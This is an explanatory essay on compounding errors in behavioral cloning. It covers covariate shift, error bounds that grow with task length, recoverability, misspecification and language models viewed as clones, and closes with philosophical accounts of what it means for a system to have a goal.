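# Whether compounding errors in behavioral cloning show that clones lack the expert's goal

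## Behavioral cloning and the question of the clone's goal

Behavioral cloning trains a machine to act by copying an expert, which can be a person or a program. The expert performs a task while a recorder logs each situation and what the expert did in it. A learning algorithm then fits a function, called the clone, that takes a situation and outputs the action the expert would have taken. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a drone that learned to fly down a forest trail from the footage of cameras on a hiker, with the hiker's walking directions as the actions to copy.

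Lane keeping is a simple example of compounding errors. A good driver keeps a car in the middle of its lane while a camera films the road and a logger records the steering angle. A neural network trained on that log then steers alone. It does well at first, but eventually it takes a bend slightly too wide and the right wheels come close to the verge. The good driver never let that happen, so the log contains no images from that position and no record of how to steer back. The network's steering is less accurate there, so the car moves farther right, the camera image looks even less like anything in the log, and the next steering angle is worse again. Pomerleau noticed this problem around 1990 while training a network to steer a converted van. As he explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a driver who keeps to the center of the road never shows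 the network a misalignment, but the network will have to correct misalignments once it drives by itself.

A cloned car that drifts off the road may lack the aim of staying on it, or its training data may simply not include examples of driving near the edge. The drift reveals something about what copying can and cannot put into a machine if the aim is missing, but if the examples are missing, it shows only what the driver recorded.

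### What the car learns from the log

The *state* is the information used to make a decision at one moment. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a driving clone in a simulator. Its state is the last quarter of a second of driving: five frames of camera images, laser-scanner readings, speed and acceleration, and a line of points that marks the lane ahead. Strictly speaking, these are observations, which give only a partial view of the true state of the car and the road. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, treats observations and states as the same for simplicity, which does little harm unless the inputs leave out something the expert could see.

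An *action* is what the car does in response. Kieto's clone outputs three numbers, throttle and brake between 0 and 1 and steering between −1 and 1. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. The expert's policy is $\pi^*$, which was the simulator's autopilot for the clone that Kieto released. The expert need not drive perfectly. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) allows the expert to be any policy and examines only how close the clone comes to it. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of decisions in the task. Kieto's car makes 20 decisions a second, so a one-minute drive has $T = 1200$.

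Training turns the log into $M$ pairs of a state $s_j$ and the expert's action $a_j$, and looks for the policy with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, \pi(s_j)\big)$$

The loss $\ell$ measures the mismatch on one pair. For a continuous quantity such as the steering angle, Santana uses the squared difference between the two angles. Where the actions form a short list (left, straight, right), the loss is $-\ln \pi(a_j \mid s_j)$, which falls to zero as the clone's probability for the expert's action approaches one. The *error rate* $\varepsilon$ is a simpler summary: the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the states that the expert visits. (For steering one has to fix a tolerance first, since two real numbers almost never agree exactly.)

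The formula has no term for the lane, for a crash or for arriving anywhere. An error of two degrees toward the ditch counts the same as an error of two degrees away from it. The standard procedure in Santana's textbook also discards the order of events by cutting the drives into separate pairs and shuffling them, so nothing in training compares what happens after one action with what happens after another. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, describes cloning as learning a map from states to actions without explicitly modeling the reward function, the score that measures how well the task is going. The word "explicitly" is important here. A network could come to compute something like the score internally because doing so helps it predict the driver, and the formula neither requires nor prevents this.

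### Why a good score on the log does not carry over to the road

Most statistical guarantees for supervised learning assume that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. This is often a fair approximation for a network that classifies photographs of road signs, since its answer on one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. But a car's steering at one moment determines what its camera films a moment later. Ross and Bagnell (2010) centered their analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* on this problem. The assumption fails because the learned policy influences the inputs on which its performance will depend.

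The notation here follows Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let $d_\pi$ be the distribution of states that a car meets when policy $\pi$ drives it, averaged over the $T$ steps of a drive. Cloning minimizes the expected loss over $d_{\pi^*}$, the states that the expert meets, but performance on the road depends on the loss over $d_{\hat{\pi}}$, the states that the clone meets. The difference between these two distributions is *covariate shift*. A state that the expert never or almost never reaches, such as having two wheels on the gravel, is an *off-path state*, and $\varepsilon$ carries almost no information about how the clone acts there.

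Suppose the clone errs once in a thousand decisions on the expert's states. Over a one-minute drive with 1,200 decisions, it would make 1.2 errors on average, and if the errors are independent, about 70 percent of such drives would contain at least one. If the car settles back into the lane after each error, it may be safe. But if it strays at the half-minute mark and never gets back, it can make 600 more wrong decisions, even though the clone's measured error rate on the expert's states is still one in a thousand. *Recovery* means returning to a course that achieves what the expert achieves. *Compounding error* occurs when early errors lead to states where more errors follow, so that the total grows faster than in proportion to the horizon $T$. In the worst case the total grows with the square of $T$, though Foster and colleagues identify conditions under which cloning avoids that growth.

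Ordinary causes can produce the first error. Santana lists a network too small to represent the driver's habits, a finite log, noisy sensors, delays in the controls, and the driver's own clumsy moments, which the clone copies. A low error rate on the log delays the first error but doesn't prevent it, and has little bearing on what happens afterward. Kieto's clone had an average steering error of about 0.013 on held-out moments from the recorded drives, and Kieto rightly doesn't treat this as evidence that the clone can drive.

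Trained on about 3.3 hours of recordings, the clone drove for hours without a collision on simulated roads with no other traffic. Kieto also saw it recover from large deviations, but not in a controlled test. Each recording started from a random offset of up to a quarter of a meter to the side and three degrees in heading, so the training data contained some mild corrections by the autopilot. Clones therefore do not always drift off the road, but when one recovers, it takes some care to establish how much recovery was already in its training data.

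In DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), a training method from Ross and colleagues, the clone acts, the expert gives the right action for the states the clone reached, and the clone is retrained on all the data so far. In the car example, a driver supplies the correct steering for the pictures from the verge.

Inverse reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, starts from the same demonstrations but infers a reward function under which the expert's actions are optimal. A second stage then trains a policy by trial and error to score well on that function.

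### Text prediction as cloning

A language model trained to predict text is also a clone. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) describe the correspondence in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The expert is whoever wrote the training text, and the actions are tokens, the words or pieces of words from which the model builds its output. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far. Each action appends one token to the state, and the horizon is the length of the text. The usual training objective, which raises the probability of each actual next token given the ones before it, is then the cloning loss for discrete actions.

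A half-finished proof with a false line in the middle is also an off-path state, if the writers in the training data seldom left such lines uncorrected. A model that has produced the false line must continue from it, just as the car must continue from the gravel. Rohatgi and colleagues draw the same comparison, with a self-driving car that slowly leaves the road.

The analogy between language models and behavioral clones is loose in a few places. Appending a token has a perfectly predictable effect on the text, whereas a car can skid on gravel. The "expert" behind a large body of text is many people with different goals, so it is less clear whose goal a language model would have copied, if it copied one. Developers also train chat systems further by methods other than imitation, so behavioral cloning describes only the text-prediction stage.

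A mistake in generated text can also be impossible to repair. In one experiment, Foster and colleagues had a small language model imitate another at completing strings of brackets, with success defined as closing every bracket in the right order. After a single closing bracket of the wrong kind, no continuation makes the string valid. A model's failure to recover from that mistake is no evidence about its goal, because even a model that aimed only at valid strings would fail.

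### Two readings of the same drift

On the first reading, the drifting car has no goal that would make it steer back to the lane. Training pushed it to match the expert's steering angles, so it learned a set of responses to pictures, with smooth blending between similar examples and nothing that ranks the lane above the ditch. If that is right, adding pictures of the verge to the log only adds more copied responses. The car will return from those verges and from others that look much like them, but it will fail again at the next kind of place missing from the log, such as a lane half closed for repairs.

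The rival interpretation is that the clone only lacks data. Inside the lane, it already makes small corrections toward the center, as a policy with the driver's goal would. On this view, it fails on the shoulder of the road because it hasn't learned to interpret images from there or how the car steers on gravel. A modest number of examples from the shoulder should then improve it a lot, because they would teach it where it is and how the car responds, and it would already know to steer back toward the center.

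Much writing on robot learning tends to attribute cloning failures to the data. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026), on automated driving, observes that an expert driver rarely comes close to breaking a rule, so a model trained on the driver's logs has no examples of doing so and cannot recover from states the driver never entered. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, advises diagnosing imitation failures by examining data coverage, the shift at deployment and training choices, rather than blaming supervised learning itself. One can accept these claims about coverage and still doubt that the clone has any goal. It is a stronger claim that the clone already has a goal and lacks only the examples it needs to pursue that goal reliably.

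Consider a hypothetical pair of networks, A and B. Network A finds the middle of the lane and steers toward it, while network B associates patterns in the image with steering angles. Both output the same angle for every picture in the log, so their training loss is identical, and the log alone is not enough to tell whether a clone has the expert's goal. Both may also drift, A because it cannot find the lane in a picture taken from the gravel, and B because no pattern matches, so drift alone does not show that a clone lacks the goal.

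Whether the car is like A or B affects what to do next and what to expect. An engineer who believes it is like A will collect more states, while one who believes it is like B has reason to look for a training method that builds in the objective directly. A could also act competently in places the driver never showed it, using maneuvers the driver never made, even if its goal were only close to the driver's, such as following the white line wherever it goes. B is less promising in new places, and arguably less dangerous.

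A better test than the drift would be to train the car on a hundred examples of returning to the road from the right-hand verge and then place it on the left-hand one. A policy that has only copied "steer left on gravel" will drive into the field, while one that was trying to get back to the lane, and has now learned what gravel looks like, should steer right. Something similar happened with Pomerleau's van. After training on a poorly marked dirt road with a ditch on its right, the network drove well in that direction, but in the opposite direction, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined the network's internal units and found that it had been steering largely by the position of the ditch. The network could have copied a response without having any aim, or it could have been aiming to stay on the road but using a bad landmark.

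## How copying errors grow with the length of a task

The standard mathematical account of drift is a theorem that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. It needs a score for a whole drive, so let each step cost something between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if a wheel is off the road and 0 otherwise. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ drives for $T$ steps. In the form that Ross and colleagues use, a clone with error rate $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states satisfies

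$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The bound holds for any cost that stays between 0 and 1, including one that nobody wrote down or used in training. Its right-hand side depends on the clone only through $\varepsilon$.

### Where the square comes from

Suppose the expert and the clone drive identical cars from the same starting point and meet the same bumps and gusts of wind. As long as the clone has picked the expert's action every time, the two cars are in the same place. Up to its first error, the clone therefore meets only states that the expert meets, and $\varepsilon$ describes its behavior in those states.

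Suppose the chance of an error is $\varepsilon$ at every step. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the probability that the clone has erred by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$. The proof assumes nothing about the clone after its first error, so every step from there on may cost the full 1. The expected extra cost at step $t$ is therefore at most $t\varepsilon$, and over the whole drive it is at most

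$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} t\varepsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

This is about half of $T^2\varepsilon$. The theorem needs the full amount because $\varepsilon$ is an average over the drive, and the errors may be concentrated early. For example, a clone might err with probability $T\varepsilon$ on the first step and never again on the expert's states. Its average error is still $\varepsilon$, but the chance that it has already erred is $T\varepsilon$ from the start, so the expected number of spoiled steps can reach $T^2\varepsilon$. The bound has two factors of $T$ because a longer drive gives the clone more opportunities for a first error and more steps which that error can spoil.

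Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.001$, errors are independent, and the clone never recovers from its first error. Step $t$ is then bad with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, and the expected number of bad steps is the sum of these probabilities. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, reach the same total by summing over when the first error occurs. It occurs at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, which makes that step and all later ones bad, $T-t+1$ steps in total.

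| Steps $T$ | Bad steps if the clone never returns | Upper limit, the smaller of $T$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ | Bad steps if each error costs one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 40 | 0.2 |
| 1,200 | 502 | 1,200 | 1.2 |

Doubling the drive from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of bad steps. This quadratic growth can't continue forever, since a drive of $T$ steps has at most $T$ bad ones. By 1,200 steps, a one-minute drive for Kieto's car, most drives contain an error. Beyond that length, the growth gradually approaches one extra bad step for each extra step of driving.

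The last column describes a clone that makes errors at the same rate but returns to the lane right after each one. In a 100-step task, it has about a fiftieth as many bad steps as the clone that never returns.

### A three-state problem that reaches the limit

Ross and Bagnell also gave an example in which the extra cost grows with $T^2\varepsilon$, and Foster and colleagues note that three states are enough for this. For the car, these could be the start, the lane and the ditch. At the start, one action leads to the lane and the other to the ditch. Driving in the lane has no cost, while the wrong turn has a cost of 1, as does every later step in the ditch. The expert always turns into the lane, so its total cost is zero.

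Suppose the clone takes the wrong turn at the start with probability $T\varepsilon$ and drives perfectly in the lane. The start is one of the $T$ steps in the expert's drive, so the clone's average error rate on the expert's states is $\varepsilon$. If it takes the wrong turn, it loses all $T$ steps, so its expected cost is exactly $T^2\varepsilon$. With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the clone ends up in the ditch on one drive in ten, and its expected cost is 10.

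In one version of the problem, no action gets the car out of the ditch. In the other, one action returns it to the lane. The expert would take that action, but the clone, whose log contains no ditch, always takes the other one. The clone's error rate and expected cost are the same in both versions.

Errors can also spread when the clone goes on applying the right rule. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a program learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the correct previous item, with error rate $\varepsilon$. When it has to run on its own outputs, its expected number of mistakes is

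$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

A very simple case gives exactly this count. Suppose the true sequence repeats one of two possible symbols, and the program copies the previous symbol but flips it with probability $\varepsilon$. After one flip, it keeps copying the wrong symbol until a second flip happens to correct it. For $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the formula gives 4.7 mistakes, close to the 4.9 for the car that never returns.

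### Recoverability

The two versions of the ditch differ in *recoverability*, written $u$: the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. Let $Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a)$ be the expected cost of the rest of the drive when the car is in state $s$ at step $t$, takes action $a$, and then has the expert at the wheel. Then

$$u = \max_{s,\,a,\,t}\left[\,Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q_t^{\pi^*}(s,\pi^*(s))\,\right]$$

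The name is a little misleading, because a small $u$ means recovery is easy. In the ditch with no way out, $u=T$, while in the ditch with an exit, $u=2$, because the wrong turn takes one step and the expert needs one more to drive out.

This formula doesn't include the clone, so $u$ depends only on the expert and the environment. Ross and colleagues take the maximum only over states that the clone reaches, so in their version the clone affects which states count, but not how much harm a wrong action does in each. They point out that $u$ stays constant as $T$ grows if, after someone else's mistake, the expert gets back within a few steps to roughly where it would have been without the mistake. Completing a string of brackets is at the other extreme, because one closing bracket of the wrong kind loses the whole reward.

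A small $u$ does not by itself protect the clone. The clone in the second ditch pays $T^2\varepsilon$ although $u$ is only 2. What Ross and colleagues prove is that

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon'$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is the clone's error rate on the states that the clone *itself* reaches. Their proof hands the wheel from the clone to the expert one step later each time, and each such delay costs at most $u$ times the chance of a disagreement at that step. In the ditch example with $T=100$, the clone disagrees with the expert on 0.1 percent of the decisions along the expert's drives and on 10 percent of the decisions along its own. Cloning measures and reduces the first figure, whereas DAgger works on the second, which is how it obtains a bound linear in $T$ when $u$ is small.

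It helps to check $u$ before interpreting a clone's drift. If $u$ is close to $T$, the drift may have begun with a mistake that the expert could not have repaired either, such as the wrong bracket. If $u$ is small, the expert could have recovered where the clone did not, but the clone might have lacked either the goal or examples of how to recover.

### When no algorithm can avoid the square

The 2010 theorem takes $\varepsilon$ as given, so it doesn't establish whether cloning would ever produce the clone that makes the bound tight. On Ross and Bagnell's example it wouldn't, because, as Rajaraman and colleagues point out, a single demonstration is enough for cloning to match the expert exactly. The same is true of the three-state problem above, where every demonstration passes through the start and shows which way the expert turns there.

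They therefore asked how well *any* algorithm can do with $n$ demonstrations. Their setting has a finite set of $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, and the expert's action in one state gives no information about its action in another state, or in the same state at a later step. A clone that copies the expert's action in every demonstrated state can then err only in states that no demonstration reached at that step. Those states have a total probability of order $|\mathcal{S}|/n$, so the clone's shortfall from the expert is at most of order $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/n$. If the task becomes twice as long, keeping this bound the same requires four times as many demonstrations.

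No algorithm can improve on this rate in general. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with a decision problem that has one dead end. In every other state, the expert's action sends the car to a freshly drawn random state, and any other action sends it to the dead end, where it earns nothing for the rest of the episode. One state comes up most of the time, and each of the others comes up with probability $1/(n+1)$. When $n$ is large, there is about a 37 percent chance that the demonstrations don't include a given rare state at a given step. When the car reaches a state missing from the demonstrations at that step, the algorithm has no information about what the expert would do there or where the actions lead, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess sends the car to the dead end.

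The result still holds if the algorithm can act on its own and ask the expert for the right action in each state it reaches. In this problem, an algorithm that goes against the expert's advice enters the dead end and learns nothing more of use in that episode. The algorithm therefore learns most by following the expert for the whole episode, which gives it just another demonstration.

An algorithm can get past this barrier if it has an *environment model*, which is knowledge of what each action leads to in each state. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a method that splits the demonstrations in half. It copies the expert wherever the first half covers the state. Elsewhere, it uses the model to choose actions whose resulting state visits match the frequencies in the second half. The shortfall is then at most of order $|\mathcal{S}|T^{3/2}/n$, an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$. In the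 dead-end problem, the model helps because it shows which actions lead to the dead end, and no demonstration ever goes there. The method gets no extra demonstrations and never observes the reward. At least some compounding error therefore comes from not knowing what actions do, and an algorithm can reduce it without being told the expert's goal.

### When the square disappears

Rajaraman and colleagues studied a setting that is harsher than most real ones. A driving network, for example, uses the same weights at every step, and what it learns on one bend carries over to the next. Foster and colleagues worked out how much difference this makes.

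They assume that the expert is deterministic, so it always does the same thing in the same state. They also assume that the class $\Pi$ of policies from which training chooses includes the expert's policy, a condition known as *realizability*. Training uses the log loss, $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, summed over the steps of $n$ complete demonstrations. If the total reward of a drive lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

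$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $T$ does not appear explicitly in the bound on the clone's shortfall, but it can enter through $R$, the maximum total reward. With *dense* rewards, where each step earns up to one point, $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. With *normalized* rewards, such as one point for arriving and none otherwise, $R=1$ and the bound doesn't grow. For example, with a million candidate policies, 1,400 demonstrations and 95 percent confidence, the clone loses at most a tenth of the maximum reward, whether the drive has 100 steps or 10,000.

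The horizon can also matter through the size of $\Pi$. A longer task doesn't necessarily add candidate policies if every step uses the same weights. But if each step has its own policy, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$, and with dense rewards the quadratic dependence on $T$ returns. Rajaraman and colleagues studied this second case, so the two results are consistent.

The reason the bound works is easiest to see when all the candidates are deterministic and training finds one that matches every recorded action. Take a candidate that would disagree with the expert at least once on a fraction $p$ of all drives. It matches all $n$ recorded drives with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any of the $|\Pi|$ candidates is that bad and still matches the whole log is at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$, and this equals $\delta$ when

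$$p = \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

So, with probability $1-\delta$, the clone departs from the expert on at most this fraction of drives. Each departure loses at most $R$, which gives the bound. The older analysis converts the $n$ drives into an error rate per step, then multiplies by $T$ to get back to whole drives. Counting whole drives throughout avoids the extra factor.

Log loss matters because training is never perfect. Summed over a drive, it equals the negative log probability that the policy assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so minimizing it fits the policy to whole drives. If training only counts mismatched actions and stops at a small average mismatch $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the shortfall can be as large as $RT\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$. With log loss, a remaining error of $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ per drive adds only on the order of $R\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$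 to the shortfall.

This result is encouraging for cloning, but it doesn't show that a clone can recover from an error. Foster and colleagues show that the first error is rare, then assume the worst about everything after it, as the derivation of $T^2\varepsilon$ does. A clone could therefore satisfy their guarantee and still be unable to recover once it is on the gravel.

### What asking the expert adds

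Before this analysis, the main argument for interactive methods such as DAgger was that they replace quadratic growth with linear growth. Foster and colleagues show that cloning already achieves linear growth under their assumptions, and that interaction cannot improve on it in general. Their counterexample has two states, two actions, two candidate policies and $u=1$, so mistakes are easy to repair. Every algorithm, interactive or not, still has a shortfall of at least a constant times $T/n$ for some choice of reward and expert. Interaction does help when each step has its own policy, because it replaces the factor $R$ in the bound with $u$, up to a logarithmic factor. This is a large gain if mistakes are easy to repair.

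Interaction can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. In one construction by Foster and colleagues, the task has only two steps. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern that takes many demonstrations to copy, but a simple second action can make up for any error in the first. A method that learns only from the log has to learn the complicated pattern. DAgger can skip the pattern and learn the repair, so the number of episodes it needs doesn't depend on how complicated the pattern is. Foster and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived, which seems fair, but it shows that recovering from an error can be far easier to learn than copying the expert's action.

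Quadratic growth remains for experts that act at random. When a driver sometimes brakes for an obstacle and sometimes swerves, the clone has to estimate how often the driver does each, and the error in such estimates shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$. With dense rewards, the shortfall is then of order $T\sqrt{\ln|\Pi|/n}$. Keeping it below a fixed level takes a number of demonstrations that grows with $T^2$, even with shared parameters, and Foster and colleagues prove that the same holds for interactive methods. The number grows only linearly with $T$ if no single action, better or worse than the expert's, changes the expected total reward by more than a constant. This condition is stricter than recoverability because it also limits how much better than the expert's an action can be.

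### The experiments

Foster and colleagues tested their prediction by training clones on tasks of different lengths. In Walker2d, a physics simulation, a stick figure must move its joints to walk right. The expert was a small neural network they had trained by trial and error and made deterministic by always using its average action. In BeamRider, an Atari game in which the player shoots enemies, the expert was an existing game-playing network. Each clone started with its expert's architecture and fresh random weights. The tasks ranged from 50 to 500 steps, and the researchers rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average was 1 at every length.

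On Walker2d the clone's shortfall was about the same at all horizons, and on BeamRider it fell slightly as the horizon grew. Foster and colleagues suspect that this is because they held the number of demonstrations fixed, so a longer horizon also meant more recorded steps to learn from. The clone had more opportunities to make a first error in a longer run, but it was also better trained. These results therefore fit the theory, but they don't show whether the clones rarely made errors or often made them and recovered. Squared error, the older loss for continuous actions, did about as well as log loss on Walker2d, so the experiment gives little support to the claim that log loss makes the difference.

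The results on generated text, from the bracket-completion task, were less clear. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the clone's shortfall increased with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, since closing longer strings correctly requires a more complex policy, which enlarges the class $\Pi$. They computed a rough measure of complexity from the expert network's weights and found that it also increased with length. In a toy driving game, where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, both the shortfall and the complexity measure increased more mildly. The explanation is plausible, but the fact that both quantities increase with $T$ is weak evidence that one causes the other, and compounding error would also make the shortfall increase.

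With continuous actions such as joint torques, small deviations can grow exponentially in some systems. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) sketches why some dependence on the horizon may be unavoidable in this setting, because fitting the expert on its own trajectories guarantees the clone's accuracy only near those trajectories.

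### Experts that the clone cannot represent

In all these experiments, the expert and clone had the same architecture, so realizability held by design. A human driver works differently from a small neural network, and can hear the tires and remember the last road sign. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls realizability impractical and treats *misspecification*, where the expert is outside the policy class, as the normal case.

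Rohatgi and colleagues examined what happens to the horizon-free guarantee when no policy in the class matches the expert exactly. They measure the gap between clone and expert by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole trajectories, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the best policy in the class is at distance $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}^2$ from the expert, log-loss cloning can produce a clone at a distance of order $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}^2 T$, where $T$ is the length of the trajectory, even with unlimited data. For example, if the best policy is at distance 0.0001 and the text is 1,000 tokens long, the clone can be at a distance of about 0.1. In such cases, the data contain enough information to find a better policy in the class, but minimizing log loss does not select it.

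The factor of $T$ is avoidable in principle. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a method that compares pairs of policies on whole trajectories gets within a constant factor of the best policy at any length, but it takes far too much computation to run on large models. They also prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including ordinary next-token training, has a factor of order $T$ in the worst case. They acknowledge that the best policy in their construction is only $2^{-T}$ away from the expert, so it is uncertain how much this result matters for models with a sizable mismatch. For a simplified family of language models, they show under a standard assumption from cryptography that no efficient algorithm can remove almost all of the growth.

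*Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures how badly a policy class fits an expert by the probability that its best policy deviates anywhere in a trajectory, and gives guarantees that weaken gradually as this probability rises. Foster and colleagues also counted errors by whole drive to remove the squared dependence on task length. Under this measure, the guarantees are stronger for a class that fails on a few drives than for one with a small flaw on every drive.

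Misspecification can't explain every case in which cloning does worse than interactive training. Developers often train a student language model on a teacher's feedback about the student's own outputs, a method called on-policy distillation. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that this method tends to beat plain imitation of the teacher's outputs even when both models have the same architecture, and they attribute the advantage to noise in the demonstrations. In their setup, the demonstrator follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and does something else with probability $\eta$, and the student should match the good policy rather than the noisy demonstrator.

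The number of demonstrations that cloning needs then grows in proportion to $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, which is exponential in the horizon. With 5 percent noise, this factor is about 190 for 100 steps and about 32,000 for 200. The factor is close to the reciprocal of the chance that a demonstration contains no noise, which at the same noise level is about one in 170 for 100 steps. If the student acts and the noisy expert comments on the states it reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially with $T$. Sriraman and colleagues tested a version of this method on sums of 31 numbers and on school mathematics problems. It did much better than cloning when the teacher was noisy and about as well when the teacher was clean.

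This is consistent with Foster and colleagues, who compare the clone with the demonstrator's actual behavior. A clone can match a driver who sometimes swerves. It is much harder to infer from that driver's log how someone who never swerves would drive, and to drive that way for a long time.

### One bound for a lookup table and a planner

The original theorem gives an upper bound for the worst case, and its only assumption about the policy is how often it disagrees with the expert in states the expert visits. Both a lookup table that pairs states with actions and a planner that has the expert's goal but uses a map that is wrong in places can satisfy that assumption.

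The table and the planner could both be clones in the three-state problem, in the version where the ditch has an exit. Suppose each takes the wrong turn on one drive in ten, with $T=100$, so that each has an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states. Suppose also that the table contains the right action for the ditch, perhaps because the ditch resembles some other state in the log. Its loss is then 2 for each wrong turn, or 0.2 per drive on average. Unlike the table, the planner has the goal of getting back to the lane, but if its map shows the exit on the wrong side, it keeps choosing the wrong action and stays in the ditch, and its average loss is 10 per drive. The theorem gives the same limit of 10 for both.

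The theorem also does not predict that any particular clone will drift. The bound is consistent with both Kieto's clone, which drove for hours without a collision, and a clone that leaves the road at the first bend on a small share of its drives.

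## What it means for a system to have a goal

We stipulated that the planner stuck in the ditch has the expert's goal. We can't do that for a trained network, so whether a drifting clone has a goal depends partly on what "goal" means. The concept is hard to define even for animals and plants. In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) treat it as common sense that living things are goal-directed, but still call the concept philosophically problematic.

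"Goal" has four senses that matter for clones. In the *persistence* sense, a system has a goal if it reaches the same end from many starting points and despite disturbances. In the *prediction* sense, it has a goal if we can predict its behavior well by assuming it pursues that goal. In the *adaptation* sense, it has a goal if it would act differently if its actions had different effects. In the *representation* sense, it has a goal if something inside it represents the target and it uses that representation to choose actions in varied circumstances. A car that fails to return from the gravel can lack a goal in some of these senses and have one in others.

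### Persistence

In 1943, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, tried to give "purpose" a meaning that fits machines and animals alike. Their example of a machine with a purpose of its own is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its hands move toward no particular final state, and a gun can serve somebody's purpose without having one. The torpedo differs from both because it works by *negative feedback*, which means that its remaining error relative to the target controls its next correction. A simple lane-keeping rule does the same if it removes a fixed fraction $k$ of the car's offset $x$ from the center at each step:

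$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t$$

With $k=0.5$, an offset of 40 centimeters shrinks to 20, then 10, then 5.

Braithwaite, Sommerhoff and Nagel developed related theories of goal-directedness in the 1950s and early 1960s. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, reduces what they share to two conditions. A system is *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates for any disturbance, within a certain range, that would otherwise have prevented the outcome. A falcon hunting in a field meets both conditions, since it heads for its prey from wherever it starts and changes course when the prey does. Neither condition refers to wants or intentions, which appealed to supporters of the theories because they hoped to explain goals in purely mechanical terms.

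Without the phrase "within a certain range", nothing would count as having a goal. A falcon can't compensate for a hurricane, and a human body can't hold its temperature in a furnace. A claim about persistence therefore needs both an outcome and a set of disturbances. Suppose a clone can get back to the middle of the lane from up to 30 centimeters away, and a driver can get back from anywhere on the verge. Both are persistent with respect to the middle of the lane over small offsets, but only the driver is persistent over the whole width of the verge.

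If the clone fails to return from the gravel, then by definition it lacks the goal of lane keeping over a range that includes gravel. It still has that goal over small offsets. The theory doesn't specify how wide the range must be for a system to have the goal without qualification, so two people can agree on everything the car does and still disagree about whether it has the goal in that sense. It seems fair to exclude at least the disturbances that the expert couldn't recover from either, such as the wrong closing bracket.

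A single behavior can also combine a wide range with a narrow one. In the 1930s, the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen studied how a greylag goose retrieves an egg that has rolled out of its nest. The goose hooks its bill over the egg and draws it back, making small sideways movements that keep the egg from slipping off. When the researchers took the egg away halfway through, the goose kept drawing its bill back to the nest, though the sideways movements largely stopped. During a pull, then, the goose compensates for a wobbling egg but not for a missing one. Rosenblueth and Wiener's paper describes a similar case, in which a snake strikes at a frog and gets no information from it once the strike has begun. The paper does not conclude that the snake has no purpose, because it requires only that there be signals from the goal at some time, and the snake had them before it moved.

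The digger wasp is a more famous example of rigid behavior. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a wasp leave a paralyzed cricket at the mouth of her burrow while she went in to inspect it. He moved the cricket a short distance. The wasp came out, dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre repeated this about forty times, and she did the same each time. Later writers on minds and machines used the story to show that seemingly intelligent behavior can be a fixed program. In *The Sphex story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced these retellings and objected that they left out another colony Fabre had described, where the wasps gave up the extra inspection after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

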